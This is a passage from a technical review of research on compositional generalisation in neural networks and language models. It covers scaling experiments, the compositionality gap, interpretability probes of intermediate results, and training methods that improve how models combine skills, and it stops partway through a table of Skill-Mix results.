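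Their definition starts with a compositional task family that has M modules. Each task combines up to K of them, so the number of possible tasks grows roughly as M^K. The family must meet two conditions. First, different combinations must produce different tasks, so that every component matters. Second, the shortest program that builds the tasks from their components must not grow exponentially with K, which means the tasks must share a common rule. The second condition excludes a list of unrelated tasks, which the general principle of compositionality would allow.

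A network generalises compositionally on such a family if it can learn all the tasks in it from relatively few of them. More precisely, there must be a set of training tasks, whose size grows more slowly than exponentially with K, such that a network with the lowest possible error on the training tasks also has the lowest possible error on the whole family.

In the main experiment, each module was a grid of numbers, Θ. To create a task, the experimenters chose up to K modules, multiplied each by an amount z, and added them together. The result supplied the weights of a small network, which turned an input x into the correct output:

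f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σ z_k Θ_k x).

Here Ω is a set of weights that all tasks share, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second network received x and a description of the task, and had to produce the same output as the first. To succeed on a new task, it had to work out what each module contributes and how the contributions add up.

Performance on new combinations rose as the experimenters added modules, allowed more of them in each task, or held out a smaller share of the tasks. The number of training tasks a network needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough data, larger networks did better, even though they have more room to memorise the training tasks.

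With 16 modules and up to three in each task, the networks' outputs on new combinations accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. This held whether the task description was a list of the amounts, an instruction in words, a scrambled code or a few solved examples, although some forms required a larger network.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate any of these task families without memorising it. To stay within an error of ε, the number of units it needs grows only as

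1/√ε + M.

Doubling the number of modules from 16 to 32 raises the number of ways to choose three from 560 to 4,960. The number of combinations to memorise therefore grows almost ninefold, while the part of the general solution's size that depends on the modules only doubles. The general solution becomes smaller relative to memorisation as the family grows, which may be why large networks find it. The theorem proves only that a network implementing this solution exists, not that large networks will find it.

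Success also required every module to appear in training and the modules to be connected through the tasks they shared. If module A appears only with B, and C only with D, different rules can fit all the training tasks but give different results for A combined with C. Results were also worse when a few modules were rare in training, but not when a few were especially common. Similarly, Lake and Baroni first trained their networks on "jump" only by itself, and performance improved once the training data included enough combinations containing it.

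This is the best evidence that scaling can produce compositional generalisation, because the experimenters controlled the data and varied its scale. But most of the networks were multilayer perceptrons, a simple design in which each layer feeds the next, and none was a language model. In a further experiment, transformers learned from less data. For language models, the main uncertainty is whether pretraining data connects all the modules that make up language or mathematics. Nobody can check this, because nobody has a list of those modules.

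Redhardt and colleagues could read the components of the task from a network's internal activity with a simple linear method if the network generalised well, but not if it generalised badly. The unsuccessful networks lost this information in later layers even when they received the components directly as input. The same correlation between readable components and good generalisation appeared in four image generators, across the sets of pictures they had to compose. In Dhar and colleagues' adjective experiments, by contrast, the internal information stayed much the same while the scores rose and fell, as one would expect if many of the scores reflected a model's usual answer and not its ability.

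### Which combinations improve with size

In *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, Xu and colleagues tested language models on made-up notation that is unlikely to occur on the web. For example, an asterisk before a word means the model should put the word in capitals, and brackets around two words mean it should swap them. The prompt demonstrates each operation separately. The model then has to apply both to "( * bell * ford )" and write "FORD BELL".

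They distinguished two ways of combining operations. Some tasks apply each operation to a separate part of the input. For example, putting words in capitals and adding one to numbers turns "684 cat" into "685 CAT". Other tasks apply one operation to the result of another, as in the example with "bell" and "ford". The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three sizes of Llama 2.

| Combined operations | Kind of combination | 7B | 13B | 70B |
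|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, add one | Separate parts | 74 | 69 | 97 |
| Past tense, add one | Separate parts | 32 | 80 | 80 |
| Capitals, swap | Steps | 7 | 1 | 37 |
| Capitals, add two numbers written as words | Steps | 3 | 23 | 44 |
| Past tense, swap | Steps | 0 | 1 | 62 |
| Opposite, swap | Steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two arithmetic operations | Steps | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models combine separate parts fairly well and improve with size, but that they usually do badly on tasks with several steps, where size generally does not help. The conclusion about tasks with several steps is too pessimistic for Llama 2, which improved considerably with size on three of the five. It fits the older Llama 1 models better. On the task combining the past tense and swapping, the smallest Llama 1 model got 57% right and the largest got 5%.

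Xu and colleagues tested the operations separately on the same models. All three sizes of Llama 2 were at least 99% accurate at writing capitals and at swapping words, so the rise from 7% to 37% on the combination cannot come from better single skills. The 70-billion-parameter model still had great difficulty combining the operations, since it would have scored close to 100% if it had combined them perfectly.

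The arithmetic task is less clear. The largest Llama 2 model got the separate operations right 43% and 90% of the time, so weakness in the individual skills was part of the problem. If its errors were independent, though, it should have scored about 39% on the combined task, but it scored 1%.

Part of the difficulty may be understanding the request. When the prompt included examples that combined capitalisation and swapping, all three sizes of Llama 2 scored between 96% and 100%. They could do both operations at once, but usually did not infer from separate examples that they should. People might also hesitate over the unfamiliar notation, although Xu and colleagues consider the combination obvious to people.

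These results support the claim that scaling can improve compositional ability in language models, at least for some combinations. However, scaling does not necessarily shrink the compositionality gap, a related measure of the share of cases in which a model gets every separate step right but the combined question wrong.

### The method of adaptation matters

The effect of model size was already in doubt before the current generation of models. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) had models translate sentences into formal commands or database queries. They used T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and PaLM models with 8 billion to 540 billion, and compared three ways of adapting a model to the task.

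With fine-tuning, which trains all of the model's parameters on examples of the task, larger models generally did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. With in-context learning, where the model only sees examples in its prompt, accuracy rose with size, but the largest model usually still did worse than much smaller fine-tuned ones. Prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a small set of added parameters, benefited more from size than fine-tuning did and sometimes outperformed it.

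In one example, a larger model did worse than a smaller one on the request "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team". The training data contained few requests that involved both a calendar and a list of colleagues. The smallest T5 model correctly translated "with my team" as an instruction to look up the user's team and invite its members. The largest titled the meeting "Team Meeting" instead, which kept the whole command in familiar calendar language.

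Other mistakes reflected how often sequences appeared in the training data. Asked which river flows through a place, the largest T5 model produced the code for a river located there. The training data contained that sequence 51 times and the correct one 4 times. In 72% of this model's errors on that test, the sequence it produced was more common in the training data than the correct one.

Instruction tuning also changes a model's parameters, so it might cause similar overfitting. But it normally covers many kinds of task, which may keep a model from relying so heavily on the patterns of any one. The experiments with adjectives cannot show which happens, because the tuned models' low scores may come from the prompts or the scoring.

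Qiu and colleagues also scored the same models on ordinary test items, which resembled the training data. This comes closer than the adjective studies to measuring both compositional ability and performance. But even the smallest fine-tuned models scored 100% on the ordinary items in the artificial datasets, so there was no improvement for compositional ability to explain. Ordinary items from the same task are also a narrow measure of performance.

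### The study that is missing

These studies provide at most the weakest grade of evidence that compositional generalisation explains performance, namely that the two rise together. Dhar and Søgaard do not fully meet that standard because they measured only one of the two. Redhardt and colleagues provide strong evidence that scale can cause compositional generalisation, but their experiment does not show that compositional generalisation improves performance at anything else.

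A better study would measure compositional ability and task performance on the same models. It would need a family of models that differ in size but otherwise had the same training. Qiu and colleagues could not meet this requirement with GPT-3 because its parameters were not public. Two sizes per family, as in both adjective studies, are too few, because any two scores that rise between two models will appear perfectly correlated. The study would need perhaps six or more sizes, several training runs at each size, and an instruction-tuned version of every model, all tuned on the same examples.

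Each model would take two sets of tests. The first would estimate compositional ability by testing new combinations of operations, like those of Xu and colleagues, and each operation by itself. The second would be a benchmark with a different format and content, scored separately for questions that require combining skills and questions that require only recall. For every test with a fixed set of answers, the researchers would report how often the model gave each answer and what score it would get by always giving the same one.

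The most informative comparison would be among models of the same size that perform the separate operations equally well. If composition explains part of their performance, the models that combine operations better should also score higher on the benchmark's combined questions, with little or no advantage in recall. A training run that was better in general would more likely raise both scores.

The tuned models would test the other half of Dhar and Søgaard's conclusion, that instruction tuning should raise benchmark scores without a matching rise in compositional ability. The researchers would have to prompt each tuned model both in the format it was trained on and in plain text. If the tuned models combined operations better in their own format, the apparent difference between scaling and instruction tuning might come from the prompts.

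## Correct answers reached without composing

Even if a study found that models with more compositional ability scored higher on benchmark questions that combine facts, researchers would still need to know whether the models composed when they answered those questions. Language models often fail to combine facts they know, and they sometimes answer such questions correctly with no sign of the intermediate step.

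### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

Press and colleagues described the compositionality gap in 2022. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions that required two facts, and the models often got these wrong even when they answered a separate question about each fact correctly. The gap is

(A − B) / A,

where A is the number of cases in which a model gets both steps right, and B is the number of those in which it also gets the combined question right.

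Suppose a test names 100 books and asks for each author's birth year. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the steps are to name John Boyne as the author and to give 1971 as his birth year. If a model gets both steps right for 60 books, but the combined question right for only 36 of those, the gap is (60 − 36) / 60 = 40%. The other 40 books do not count, because the model lacked at least one of the facts.

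The gap compares the steps and the whole on the same books, so it avoids the main problems of the independence baseline, but it has its own weaknesses. A larger model knows about more obscure books, which then enter the calculation, so its gap may stay the same even if it is better at combining facts about famous ones. A model may also get a fact right by luck. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, counted a fact as known only if a model correctly answered several differently worded questions about it. Without this check, their models' failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 points higher.

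Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on 18 tasks. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and one new input, with no description of the task. Llama 3 (3B) failed on the combination in 20% to 100%, depending on the task, of the cases where it could do every step. They compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each.

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
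|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B) and Llama 3 (405B) | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 (1B) and OLMo 2 (32B) | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The gap shrank as models got larger, but by less and less. It did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion parameters.

The largest difference is between GPT-4o and o4-mini, a reasoning model that could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered. This difference can't confidently be credited to the written reasoning, because OpenAI has not published how it built either model. They may differ in size, training data and training method, and both may have had access to outside tools. DeepSeek's reasoning model improved by only ten points.

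Part of the gap probably arose because the models had trouble working out the task from the examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained but shrank faster as model size increased, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

### The gap in newer models

In October 2026, strong open models still often failed to combine facts they knew when they had to answer without written reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions built from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and counted a chain only if the model knew every fact in it. Versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-fact questions and at most 12% of those with four or more facts.

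The same models answered every two-fact question correctly when the prompt stated the facts. The researchers invented names for the people and places and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains, so the models could not rely on memory. The models can therefore combine two facts without writing anything down, but they have difficulty when they must also recall those facts.

Some closed models have also improved at this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions that link unrelated subjects, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium). Without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. These are plain accuracy scores, so some failures may be due to missing facts. For Gemini's 60% score, the question was followed by a meaningless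 count from 1 to 300, which gave the model more computation but no intermediate results. Without the count, it scored 46%.

Written reasoning narrows the gap but does not close it. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models on multiple-choice questions with four steps, at least one of them mathematical. When the models could do all four steps separately, they chose the right answer about 60% of the time without written reasoning and about 82% with it, leaving gaps of about 40% and 18%. If the models guessed among the four options whenever they could not combine the steps, the true gaps would be nearer 53% and 24%, because some guesses would be right.

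*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason for the gap. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts and on some two-fact combinations. The model learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had served as the second step of other combinations in training. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, the model knew the fact, but its accuracy on new combinations stayed near chance however long it was trained.

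When the model recalled a single fact, its lower layers retrieved the answer and its upper layers only passed it on. In a two-fact question, the lower layers retrieve the first fact, so the upper layers have to retrieve the second, which they have never learned to do. A language model might likewise store Boyne's year of birth in its lower layers but not identify him as the author until only the upper layers are left.

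Ordinary pretraining seems to fix this slowly. In *Physics of Language Models*, a 2026 report on pretraining experiments, only the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy on two-step questions about birth years. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text preceded the question.

### Looking for the step in between

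A wrong answer sometimes shows that a model began to compose. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models knew nearly all the facts in 20 two-step chains but combined only about half of them. A typical mistake was to answer "Denmark", the result of the first step, when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A right answer doesn't show whether the model composed, so researchers have to look inside the model.

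At each position in the text, a language model keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, it converts the list into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the program outputs a token with a high score. The logit lens, which revealed "authentic" as an intermediate step towards "auténtico", applies the same conversion after earlier layers.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used this method to find the reciprocal rank of the intermediate result at each layer. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the author's name is at the top of the list, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. They took the highest value at any layer as a sign of how compositional the processing was. Llama 3 (3B) gave enough correct answers to analyse on 12 of the 18 tasks.

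Most correct answers were clearly either compositional or direct, with 82% scoring below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Nearly all translations of opposites into Spanish showed a compositional mechanism, and almost all birth years of film directors showed a direct one. The mechanism could differ even between tasks of the same form, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling the result, and adding 100 and doubling the result.

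The mechanism was a weak predictor of accuracy. Across tasks, how visible the intermediate result was accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). With only 12 tasks, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in eight. When all tasks were pooled, the intermediate result was clearer for right answers than for wrong ones. Within single tasks, however, it was often clear in the failures too, so the pooled difference probably came from the mix of tasks.

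The geometry of the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter and leave the model, was a better predictor of the mechanism. If two inputs are (1, 2) and (2, 5), and their answers are (4, 3) and (5, 6), adding (3, 1) to either input gives its answer. A model could therefore get from input to answer with a single shift, without an intermediate step. For each task, the researchers found the shift that worked best on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked, the less visible the intermediate result was, with an r² of 0.65. Figures for four other models were similar.

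This suggests that a model answers directly when pretraining has already put inputs and answers in a simple relation, and composes when it has not. But a shift might score well on birth years partly because years have similar embeddings, so a result close to any year looks correct. The link was also weaker, at 0.30, when the researchers used a different method to read the intermediate results.

### Whether the model uses what the lens shows

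An intermediate result could be visible in a model's internal state without contributing to the answer. To check, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied part of that state from one task into another that shared its first step. For example, "practical" might be visible while the model translates the opposite of "philosophical" into German. They would copy that part of the state into a run where the model translates the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish. If the copied part carries "practical" and the model uses it, the answer should move from "auténtico" towards "práctico".

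Copying the state shifted the model only partly towards the answer built from the copied word. On the translation tasks, the average score of the original answer fell by 0.95, while that of the answer built from the copied word rose by 0.20. The German answer rose by 0.24, so the copied state also carried the other task or its finished answer. Effects were smaller on questions about companies. In arithmetic, the copied state seemed to carry mainly the other task's final result. The check therefore supports a compositional mechanism for translating opposites much better than for the other tasks.

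The evidence for direct mechanisms is weaker still, because the logit lens can miss intermediate results. Chang, Park and colleagues trained small networks that did represent intermediate results, but not necessarily in a form resembling the vocabulary (*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, 2025).

The order in which results appear inside a model is also not a reliable guide to how it reached its answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 (8B) on questions that required four facts. They could read the final answer at layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate result only at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal on questions that required two facts. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once and then selects among them, instead of completing one step before starting the next.

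Even with these doubts, a model need not compute f(x) first to solve a task that can be written as g(f(x)). Success on such a task is not by itself evidence that the model composes, so the earlier argument's third premise, that the model composes when it does the benchmark tasks, needs separate evidence.

A model's written steps are only partial evidence that it composed its answer from them. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 to write out its working for multiplication. On problems with a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from that training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. The model must have reached many of those answers in some way other than by following the steps it wrote.

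### Other routes to the right answer

One way to reach a correct answer without composing is to match familiar fragments of solutions. To multiply 7 by 49, a person might work out 7 × 9 = 63, keep the 3, carry the 6, and add it to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, which gives 343. Dziri and colleagues represented each problem as a graph of such steps. They counted how often each step in a model's working, together with all the steps leading up to it, had occurred in the training data. These fragments were significantly more common in the training data when the final answer was right.

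"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) concludes that transformers solve multi-step problems largely by matching fragments of computations seen in training, not by learning a general procedure. It found that these fragments had appeared more often in training when the model's answer was correct, but this is only a correlation. A model that had learned the procedure might also make fewer mistakes on steps it had practised often, just as people are surer of 5 × 5 than of 7 × 8.

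The stronger evidence was that after training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 did almost perfectly on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Later models can multiply larger numbers. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right in 2023, while *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% up to eight digits, though all of them failed at 15. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a perfect score on five-digit multiplication, using a harness that split each problem into parts and took votes on the results.

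A model can also get sums right by combining many rough rules, none of them a method of arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how Llama 3 (8B) and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 1.5% of the neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to produce the right answers. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. If a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers below 165, the three together single out 158.

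To test whether the model relied on these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one kind of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from other rules.

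Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It differs from both memorisation and the method children learn at school. It could correctly answer a sum the model has never seen, but it does not carry digits, which is what makes the school method work for numbers of any length. The four models read numbers up to some limit, such as 1,000, as single tokens, and models that read one digit at a time may work differently.

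### How far pattern matching can go

Chang and colleagues define "pattern matching" precisely, as swapping parts of the input that have proved interchangeable. Researchers often use the term without saying what it rules out. *Emma* and *Pride and Prejudice* have the same author, so any question about the author's life has the same answer for both. A learner that has seen several such questions answered the same way for both books can treat the titles as interchangeable. If it then learns where *Emma*'s author was born, it can give the same answer for *Pride and Prejudice*.

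The coverage of a set of training examples is every input that a learner can reach from them by such swaps. A learner that relies only on these swaps cannot be expected to succeed outside the coverage. The researchers tested this by training small transformers on two-step tasks built from random tables, which left no other regularity to exploit. Accuracy inside the coverage rose with the number of examples showing that two parts were interchangeable, while accuracy outside it stayed at chance, about one in 50, throughout training.

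They also proved how much training data such a learner needs. With n different symbols, the number of examples has to grow roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k),

where k is the number of shared examples the learner needs before it treats two parts as interchangeable. The exponent they measured was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required almost five times as much data. It stayed about the same when they made the model 20 times larger. If language models learned to combine facts only in this way, more parameters would not reduce the need for data.

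This kind of learning fails almost entirely on some questions. The answer to "How old was the author when the book came out?" depends on the book both through its author and through its publication date. *Emma* and *Pride and Prejudice* have the same author but came out in different years, so they are no longer interchangeable. On tasks with this structure, the networks formed a separate version of the intermediate result for each context and generalised poorly, even when their training data contained nearly all the possible combinations. Training them to write the intermediate result first helped but did not solve the problem.

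### Whether reusing fragments is composing

A defender of the models can reply that reusing fragments in a new problem is itself compositional generalisation, because the fragments are familiar parts. People who multiply 7 by 49 also recall 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 from memory and then combine the results.

The networks that Chang and colleagues trained give this reply some support. Inputs with the same intermediate result formed tight clusters inside the network, and interventions showed that these clusters affected the answer. A network that could learn only by swapping parts built an intermediate result and used it, as a compositional mechanism does.

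The reply is right that matching fragments and composing are not opposites, but that doesn't make them equally good explanations of performance. Which explanation fits better depends on how large the fragments are and how generally the model can join them. A model that stores whole solutions to common problems and occasionally joins two of them will do well only on problems close to its training data. If a model instead has small parts and a general way of joining them, it should succeed on a new combination as soon as it has learned the parts.

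Gareth Evans's test with a new name can be adapted to distinguish composition from memorisation, by teaching a model a new fact and checking whether it can immediately use that fact in any two-step question. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments that taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 (8B) and GPT-4o. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a familiar one. Those successes could not have come from memorised answers, since no earlier text contained the invented fact. But the failures suggest that the models' way of combining facts was not fully general.

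Questions that link unrelated subjects provide similar evidence about facts from pretraining. Greenblatt asked for the day of the month on which a Nobel laureate in Literature was born, giving the year of the prize as 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum. Lanthanum is element 57, the winner in 1957 was Albert Camus, and he was born on 7 November. Gemini 3 Pro got this right without written reasoning, along with 34% of the other three-step questions. Hardly any text connects lanthanum with Camus's birthday, so the model is very unlikely to have stored the answer, and guessing would seldom succeed. By contrast, a model could correctly name the country that hosted the Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year just because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting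 Shortcuts?*, therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

A more direct test would replace the intermediate result inside the model, as in the translation experiment, with one that never appeared with the second step in training. A model that composes generally should change its answer to fit the new result as reliably as it does for familiar pairs, whereas one that depends on fragments should do so only for pairs seen in training. Researchers would need to know which pairs appeared in training, so combination leakage limits this test to models they have trained themselves.

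## Experiments that change how well a system composes

Most of the evidence so far compares models that differ in many ways at once. Interventions provide a more direct test, because researchers make a system better at composing and see whether it then performs better. But these interventions seldom change only the system's ability to compose, and researchers often measure performance only on tasks like those in training.

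### Changing the design of the network

An early experiment started from the "jump" split of SCAN, on which an ordinary transformer scored 3.4% and an older design, the convolutional network, had reached 69.2%. A convolutional network combines only nearby words at each layer, and its gates control how much of the result passes on. Chaabouni and colleagues added similar features to the transformer. They gave each layer a gate, a single learned number that scales the output of attention. In some versions they also replaced attention with convolution, limited attention to words within a fixed distance, or let attention learn to favour certain distances between words.

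In the table, the first and last columns are percentages and the others are BLEU scores.

| Design | SCAN "jump" | German to English | Nepali to English | English to Nepali | Unseen adjective and noun pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.4 | 34.64 | 7.94 | 4.43 | 64 |
| Gate only | 17.2 | 34.28 | 7.58 | 4.36 | 70 |
| Gate and convolution | 25.7 | 33.44 | 7.59 | 4.63 | 67 |
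| Gate and fixed distance | 33.6 | 34.32 | 7.44 | 4.12 | 68 |
| Gate and learned distances | 43.0 | 34.66 | 8.40 | 5.01 | 73 |

The best design scored over twelve times as high as the ordinary transformer on "jump", but it was no better at translating German, which had plenty of training data. It improved translation between English and two languages with little training data, Nepali and Sinhala. The relative gains were 3.6% to 13.1%, though the largest was only about 0.6 BLEU points.

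The last column comes from a version of the "jump" test in French, where some adjectives go before the noun and others after it. In the training data, "response" appeared only with "specific", which follows the noun. The test sentences paired it with adjectives that come before the noun, such as "new". The best design used both the right adjective and the right noun in 73% of its translations, a relative gain of 14% over the ordinary transformer. But BLEU, which scores the whole sentence, was nearly the same for both designs on the 659 test sentences (41.43 and 40.86).

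The better composer was therefore also the better translator only for some combinations of language, amount of data and scoring rule. The table also gives reason to doubt that better composing caused the gains. Limiting attention to a fixed distance raised the "jump" score tenfold, but that design translated Nepali and Sinhala worse than the ordinary transformer in both directions. The learned distances may have helped in some other way, perhaps by making local grammar easier to learn from few examples. Chaabouni and colleagues also trained a new network for each dataset, so the SCAN scores show what a design tends to learn but don't measure how well the network that translated Nepali could compose.

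### Training on single skills or on whole tasks

Later experiments have mostly kept the transformer and changed its training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tested whether reinforcement learning on separate skills teaches a model to combine them. The skills were operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. In a single-skill problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed problem, it might then also have to delete the number at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model got a reward only if its final answer was right.

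The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, for 30 steps each, one on single-skill problems and the other on composed problems. For data structures, the composed training problems had 5 to 10 operations, and the test problems had up to 30.

On chains that repeat one skill, here insertion, the copy trained on whole chains improved at both single operations and whole chains. The copy trained on single operations improved at those but only marginally at whole chains. On chains that mix insertions with deletions, single-skill training gave little or no benefit, and the copy trained on whole chains was again about as good at single operations as the copy trained only on those. Two other small models, OLMo 3 (7B) and Llama 3.1 (8B), showed the same pattern.

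The difference was largest on branch-merge graphs, where the model had to build a segment tree. All the copies, including the one without extra training, were almost perfect at the separate skills. But the copy trained on those skills did little better on whole trees than the one without extra training, and its accuracy soon fell to nearly zero as the trees grew. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also fell sharply as the trees grew.

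This experiment includes the necessary control group. At the two harder levels, the groups were about equally good at separate skills, so weaker single skills don't explain why one group did so much worse on whole tasks. However, the groups did not get equal practice, even though they had the same number of steps. Each composed problem in the chains had at least five operations, so the group trained on them carried out several times as many operations. It also practised keeping track of a long calculation, which may account for part of its advantage.

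The benefit of composed training extended to search trees that were either more balanced or less balanced than those in training. The benefit was only modest when the same kind of problem appeared as a story about patients booking clinic appointments, and the model first had to translate the story into a search tree.

### How small errors add up

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* explains the difference with a limit on how often a model can fail a composed task:

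P(failure) ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the model's error rate on single-skill problems, averaged over the situations in its training. For each situation, one adds up its probability at each step of the composed task, then divides the sum by its frequency in single-skill training. The coverage factor C is the largest of these ratios.

If a task has 20 steps and each situation is as common in the composed task as in training, C is 20. An error rate of 1% then allows a failure rate of up to 20%, close to the 18% that independent errors would produce. But if one situation is ten times as common in the composed task as in training, C is at least 200. The limit is then at least 200%, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. Switching between skills can create such situations, because a deletion may leave a list unlike any in the model's single-skill training.

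Branch-merge graphs are even harder because several operations may be ready at once and the model has to choose among them. Single-skill problems never include this choice, so a model could score perfectly on them and still fail on whole trees.

This difficulty doesn't arise in the other direction, because the first step of a composed task is itself a single-skill problem. If a mistake in that step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that fails 10% of composed tasks can get the first step wrong in at most 10% of them.

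The theory gives an upper limit on failure, so it shows why single-skill training may not be enough but does not prove that such training must fail. It also covers both a model that makes a few errors at every step and one that cannot handle the transitions between steps, but only the second problem is clearly a weakness in composing.

A pilot study tested for the same pattern in software tool use. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 300 requests that each needed a single function call, and another on 300 that each needed several, such as looking up the weather in different cities. The first copy did poorly on requests for several calls, while the second did well on both kinds. A simpler explanation is that the first copy learned to stop after one call, because every rewarded answer in its training contained exactly one. The model also had to write all the calls at once, so it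 never had to use the result of one call in the next.

### Learning to nest functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has. The skills were functions that transform strings of letters. If f reversed a string and g repeated it, for example, g(f(ab)) would be "baba". The model first learned each function separately through next-token training. They report that reinforcement learning on single functions then made the model good at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. When the reinforcement learning used simple combinations instead, the model learned to combine functions, including new pairs and chains of more than two.

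The model already knew the functions, so the gain most likely came from better composing. The ability also carried over to a different task, where the model had learned the separate skills but had never practised combining them. This transfer is stronger evidence of a general ability than success on longer chains of the same functions. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

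*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability to compose skills but not create it. The problems were chains of calculations in a finite number system, with each calculation using the result of the one before. The model first had supervised training, then reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations. If the supervised examples included chains of two, the model improved substantially on longer chains. Otherwise it did not improve at all, even though it had the separate skills.

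The two findings may be compatible. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already gets right some of the time. A model that has never joined two steps may almost never solve a chain of three, so it would get almost no reward to learn from. Training on simple combinations first, as Yuan and colleagues did, could avoid this.

In mathematics, practising skills separately was again not enough for models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of skills, with the two skills in each pair practised separately. The models often reached more than 69% accuracy on each skill, but in almost all cases they still failed on problems that needed both.

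It can also be hard to tell whether a model has become better at composing or better at handling longer solutions. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree. The tree for (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced, while the tree for a − (b × (c + d)) leans to the right. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers and with tree shapes absent from their training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first. Trees that leaned right remained difficult even at the same depth, so the structure of a solution mattered as well as its length.

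*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on four older benchmarks. With a simple reward for right answers, reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on longer SCAN commands from 11.9% to 18.5%, and on COGS from 81.1% to 83.9%. When the models could make many attempts at each problem, the two methods did about equally well. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing better among answers the models could already produce. All four benchmarks tested composition, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models improved at anything else.

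### Practising combinations of writing skills

Supervised training can also improve how well a model combines skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained two small models on 13,957 short texts written by GPT-4, each illustrating one, two or three skills from Skill-Mix. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, such as metaphor. The researchers then asked the models to combine other skills, including logic and common sense, which had appeared only in the single-skill texts.

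The table gives the percentage of combinations of these other skills for which Llama 2 (13B) earned full marks. The researchers used a version trained only on single skills to check whether the improvement came from knowing each skill better.

| Training texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One skill | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
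| One or two skills | 95 | 75 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
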